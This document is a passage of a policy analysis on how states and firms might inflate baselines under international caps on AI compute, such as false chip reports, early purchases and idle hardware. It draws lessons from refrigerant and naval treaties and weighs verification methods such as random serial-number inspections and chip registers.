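The state can add 170,000 chips and still claim to have made the cut. Deeper cuts reduce the problem but don't remove it.

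| Required cut | Honest allowance | Allowance after the false report | Change from true holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900,000 | 1,170,000 | +17% |
| 25% | 750,000 | 975,000 | −2.5% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 650,000 | −35% |

This state would not have to give up any chips unless the cut exceeded 23 per cent. A state that only wanted to avoid a 10 per cent cut could do so by overstating its holdings by just over 11 per cent.

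A rival that also holds 1.0 million chips and reports them honestly ends up with 900,000, so the false report turns equality into a lead of 30 per cent. In this respect, caps on compute are more like OPEC's quotas than like limits on refrigerants. A padded HFC baseline does little harm to any one country because the whole world shares the harm, but if a military power pads its compute baseline, its rival may see a threat. Rivals would therefore check each other's figures much more closely than the parties to the Montreal Protocol do, but each would also have a stronger reason to pad its own in case the other already had.

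### Buying chips before the count

No compute cap has ever tested the four routes to a high baseline, so what follows is inference, mostly from the environmental cases.

Chinese refrigerant makers sold HFCs at a loss to win quota. Buying real chips to raise a baseline would probably cost less, relative to their price, because the owner can use them in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 300,000 would cost about $9.4 billion. But for a state that would want those chips eventually anyway, the only extra cost is that of buying them early, mainly interest and the loss in value as better chips appear.

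A counting date announced years ahead could therefore speed up the build-up that the cap is meant to stop. The side effects would also be worse than with HFCs, because 300,000 extra chips could train more powerful AI before the limits take effect, while stored refrigerant does no harm until someone releases it.

The supply of chips would limit this race, because few companies can make advanced ones. In the short run, one state's extra purchases partly reduce what others can buy, as when car dealers compete for scarce models. Only false reports can raise the reported world total above what the factories can produce.

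If the baseline were computation performed, a state could raise it without buying more chips. Suppose its chips are busy half the time. Running pointless jobs until they are busy 65 per cent of the time would raise its baseline by 30 per cent. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a chip all year costs about $900 in electricity, or 3 per cent of the chip's price. The paper mills in Maine inflated their baselines in a similar way.

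### Old chips and unbuilt data centres

A state could also raise its baseline by including obsolete or broken chips. If the cap is set as a number of chips, an old chip with a tenth of an H100's speed adds as much to the baseline as a new one, and the state can later replace it with the fastest chip on the market. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents removes most of this gain.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. This makes sense under a fixed threshold, because otherwise a state could declare chips broken and use them in secret. With a reported baseline, the same rule would let a state raise its baseline by keeping broken chips. The treaty would then need two lists, one of working chips that count towards the baseline and one of all chips that inspectors track.

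Idle chips raise a similar problem for the 15 per cent limit on AI companies. Larsen and Dean include spare machines and new racks not yet in use in a firm's total. A firm that installs 100,000 chips without switching them on could therefore use another 15,000 to make AI more capable. Firms would have to disclose how much of their compute was idle, so this tactic would be easy to see, but disclosure wouldn't prevent it.

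Under the withdrawn US export rule, a cloud company with the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in one restricted country. If it had reported 1.3 million instead, the limit would have been 91,000. It could also have raised the limit honestly by building more at home. The government withdrew the rule before anyone could see whether firms would do either.

Plans are even easier to exaggerate than idle hardware, as American electricity companies have found. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same data centre, then build it where they get the best offer. The utility AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 gigawatts when the state's regulator approved new terms in July 2025. These required large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they had asked for, for up to 12 years, even if they used less. The requests then fell to about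 13 gigawatts.

Some serious developers may have gone to other states, but a drop of more than half suggests that many requests were speculative. Developers only wanted a place in the queue. If that was enough to produce this many doubtful requests, a baseline that counted planned data centres would probably attract even more.

Nearly finished data centres are a harder case. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties listed their large warships, as a precedent for declaring chips. Japan had commissioned the battleship Mutsu less than three weeks before the talks opened. The Americans listed it as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it, but Japan insisted it was complete and kept it. In return, the United States kept two more new battleships, and Britain got permission to build two. A data centre with power but only half of its chips could lead to similar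 bargaining.

### Late corrections

After reporting their baselines, states would certainly find chips that they had missed, because they would have to collect figures from cloud companies, universities and other firms, some of which would misunderstand the definitions or forget a site. Most requests to revise baselines under the Montreal Protocol have been for increases. Requests to revise compute baselines would probably follow the same pattern, because officials have more reason to look for missing chips than for chips they counted twice.

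Scher and colleagues propose that states submit a register of their larger groups of chips within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Under a fixed threshold, these updates would only keep the register current. If the register also set the baseline, each update could change the baseline, and negotiators would have to decide which late additions count.

Chips are much easier to date than gas. The register would list serial numbers where they exist, and the manufacturer's records can show when each chip left the factory. A chip shipped in March 2027 can't have been in a data centre in January 2027. Mali has no such way to prove which gas cylinders arrived in 2020.

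The records wouldn't show whether the state had forgotten a chip or hidden it. If late declarations increase a state's allowance and carry no penalty, the state can hide chips at first and declare them whenever it needs the increase. If late declarations carry a harsh penalty, it will keep the chips hidden. The best compromise is probably to accept late declarations without penalizing the state or raising its baseline.

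### Generous formulas in a growing industry

Compute has been growing quickly, so an old baseline would be too tight, unlike Ukraine's under Kyoto. Suppose a state's holdings double every year and reach 1.0 million chips in the third year. Its three-year average is only 583,000, so even an allowance equal to the full baseline would force it to give up over 40 per cent of its chips. Its negotiators would demand recent figures or extra room for growth, and India or Brazil would have an even better case for this because they started late. Winning their consent would then require a generous formula, as it required the HCFC term at Kigali.

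A limit set as a percentage of a firm's current compute rises as the firm adds compute. In an example given by Larsen and Dean, a firm uses 64 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable. A 15 per cent cap would cut that by three quarters, but the firm could do as much of this work as before once its total compute had grown 4.3 times. They recognise that the effect is temporary, and estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

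Better software can make any limit on chips more generous, even if the number of chips never changes. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate:

- time to offset a 10% cut = ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 3 = 0.096 years, or about five weeks
- time to match a 30% overstatement = ln(1.3) ÷ ln 3 = 0.24 years, or about three months

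The 300,000 imaginary chips would be worth about three months of ordinary research. That still matters between close rivals, but a cap on computing power alone would soon fail even if the baselines were honest. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI methods.

### Counting chips after the fact

An overstated holding of chips is easy to test because chips stay in their racks for years and inspectors can ask to see them. Nobody can inspect a tonne of refrigerant that a technician used in 2021, since refrigerant leaks away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report published in 2025, considers physical inspections feasible immediately if states let inspectors in to count the chips and install cameras.

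They wouldn't need to see all of them. If 300,000 of the 1.3 million serial numbers are false, 23 per cent of the list is false. Suppose inspectors pick 20 numbers at random and ask for those chips:

- chance that all 20 exist = (1.0 ÷ 1.3)²⁰ = about 0.5%

On average, four or five would be missing. A state might try to show the same chips at two sites or fill racks with dead ones, so inspectors would need to read serial numbers and switch some chips on. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any chip moves, which would make it harder to shuttle chips between inspections. Tools that report a chip's location could also help stop two states from counting the same chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) assesses these tools as a way to enforce export controls.

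Hidden chips are much harder to deal with, since inspectors can't ask to see chips they don't know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect agencies to have serious difficulty finding a site with fewer than 100. A state would need 300 secret sites to hide 300,000 chips in groups of 1,000, and each site would have staff who might reveal it.

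*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A fixed limit on holdings would give China a reason to hide those chips, but a reported baseline would give it a reason to declare them, because each one would raise its allowance. The baseline would help inspectors in this one respect, but it would also reward the smuggling.

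A state would gain from reporting a high figure on the counting day and a low one once the baseline was final. The state in the example could report 1.3 million chips and later claim to have scrapped 130,000 that never existed. HFC-23 plants' incentives reversed in the same way when their credits ended.

A permanent register would make it difficult to inflate a baseline this way. If each chip stays on the register until inspectors watch its destruction, a state that invents 300,000 chips will eventually have to show them to inspectors. It also couldn't quietly remove real chips. HFC reporting has no such check, because a party's import figure for 2021 doesn't determine what it should be able to show in 2029.

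### Past computation leaves only records

A baseline that measured computation performed would lack most of these advantages. After a chip finishes a job, only logs, electricity bills and perhaps a trained model remain. The owner can edit the logs. Electricity bills are more independent, but they don't show whether the power went to useful work or to pointless jobs run to raise the baseline.

Baker and colleagues describe better methods for the future. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, and inspectors could check whether the declared jobs account for it. Inspectors could also rerun small parts of a job to see whether they get the same result. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, another 2025 report, suggests that chips could produce verifiable records of how much computation they perform. But sensors have to be in place while the computation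 happens, so they can't be used to reconstruct a baseline year that is already over.

Most of these tools aren't ready even for current use. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Company disclosures are the most developed alternative. Larsen and Dean want each firm to log every job, with the type of chip and the hours used, and an outside auditor to check the totals. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that this basic method would not work against firms trying to evade a slowdown. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to enforce a cut from 64 to 15 per cent. An equally large error in a national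 baseline could cancel more than half of a 10 per cent cut.

### Which tested rules carry over

Choosing a counting date that has already passed works even better for chips than for HFCs, because inspectors can count chips months later and use shipping records to exclude later arrivals. Normally, a past date means relying on whatever records people happened to keep. The date should be recent, because holdings grow fast, and negotiators should choose it before they announce that a cap is under discussion. Inspectors can count chips on a single day, so the baseline doesn't need to be a long average.

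Another promising approach is to take the lower of two figures, the state's own register and manufacturers' records of what they shipped there. Outside estimates of chip supply, such as those by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, could provide a rough check on both. The method would work worst for China, because some of its chips come from domestic manufacturers that answer to the same government, and even honest shipping records would omit smuggled chips. Using the lower figure would also remove China's reason to declare smuggled chips.

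Fixed thresholds avoid baseline inflation entirely, and heavy users may accept them more readily for compute than for gases. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state could keep all its chips as long as it didn't use them for banned training. But the limit on training would be very strict for a large holder. By their assumptions about speed and use, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a million could do it in 17 minutes. Verifying what the chips are doing would then be harder than verifying how many there are.

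Benchmarks would be hard to use because AI companies have no common product like a tonne of clinker. Charging for claimed capacity, as AEP Ohio does, would work better for planned data centres. A state could count a planned centre towards a baseline only if the builders had paid a large deposit, which they would lose if the chips never arrived.

Penalties would work well against states that invent chips but poorly against states that hide them. Random inspections would almost certainly expose a 30 per cent overstatement, so taking back slightly more than the false allowance would leave a state worse off for lying. If inspectors found only one hidden chip in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten chips for each one found. Even that might not deter a state that expected to build a decisive lead in AI before it was caught.
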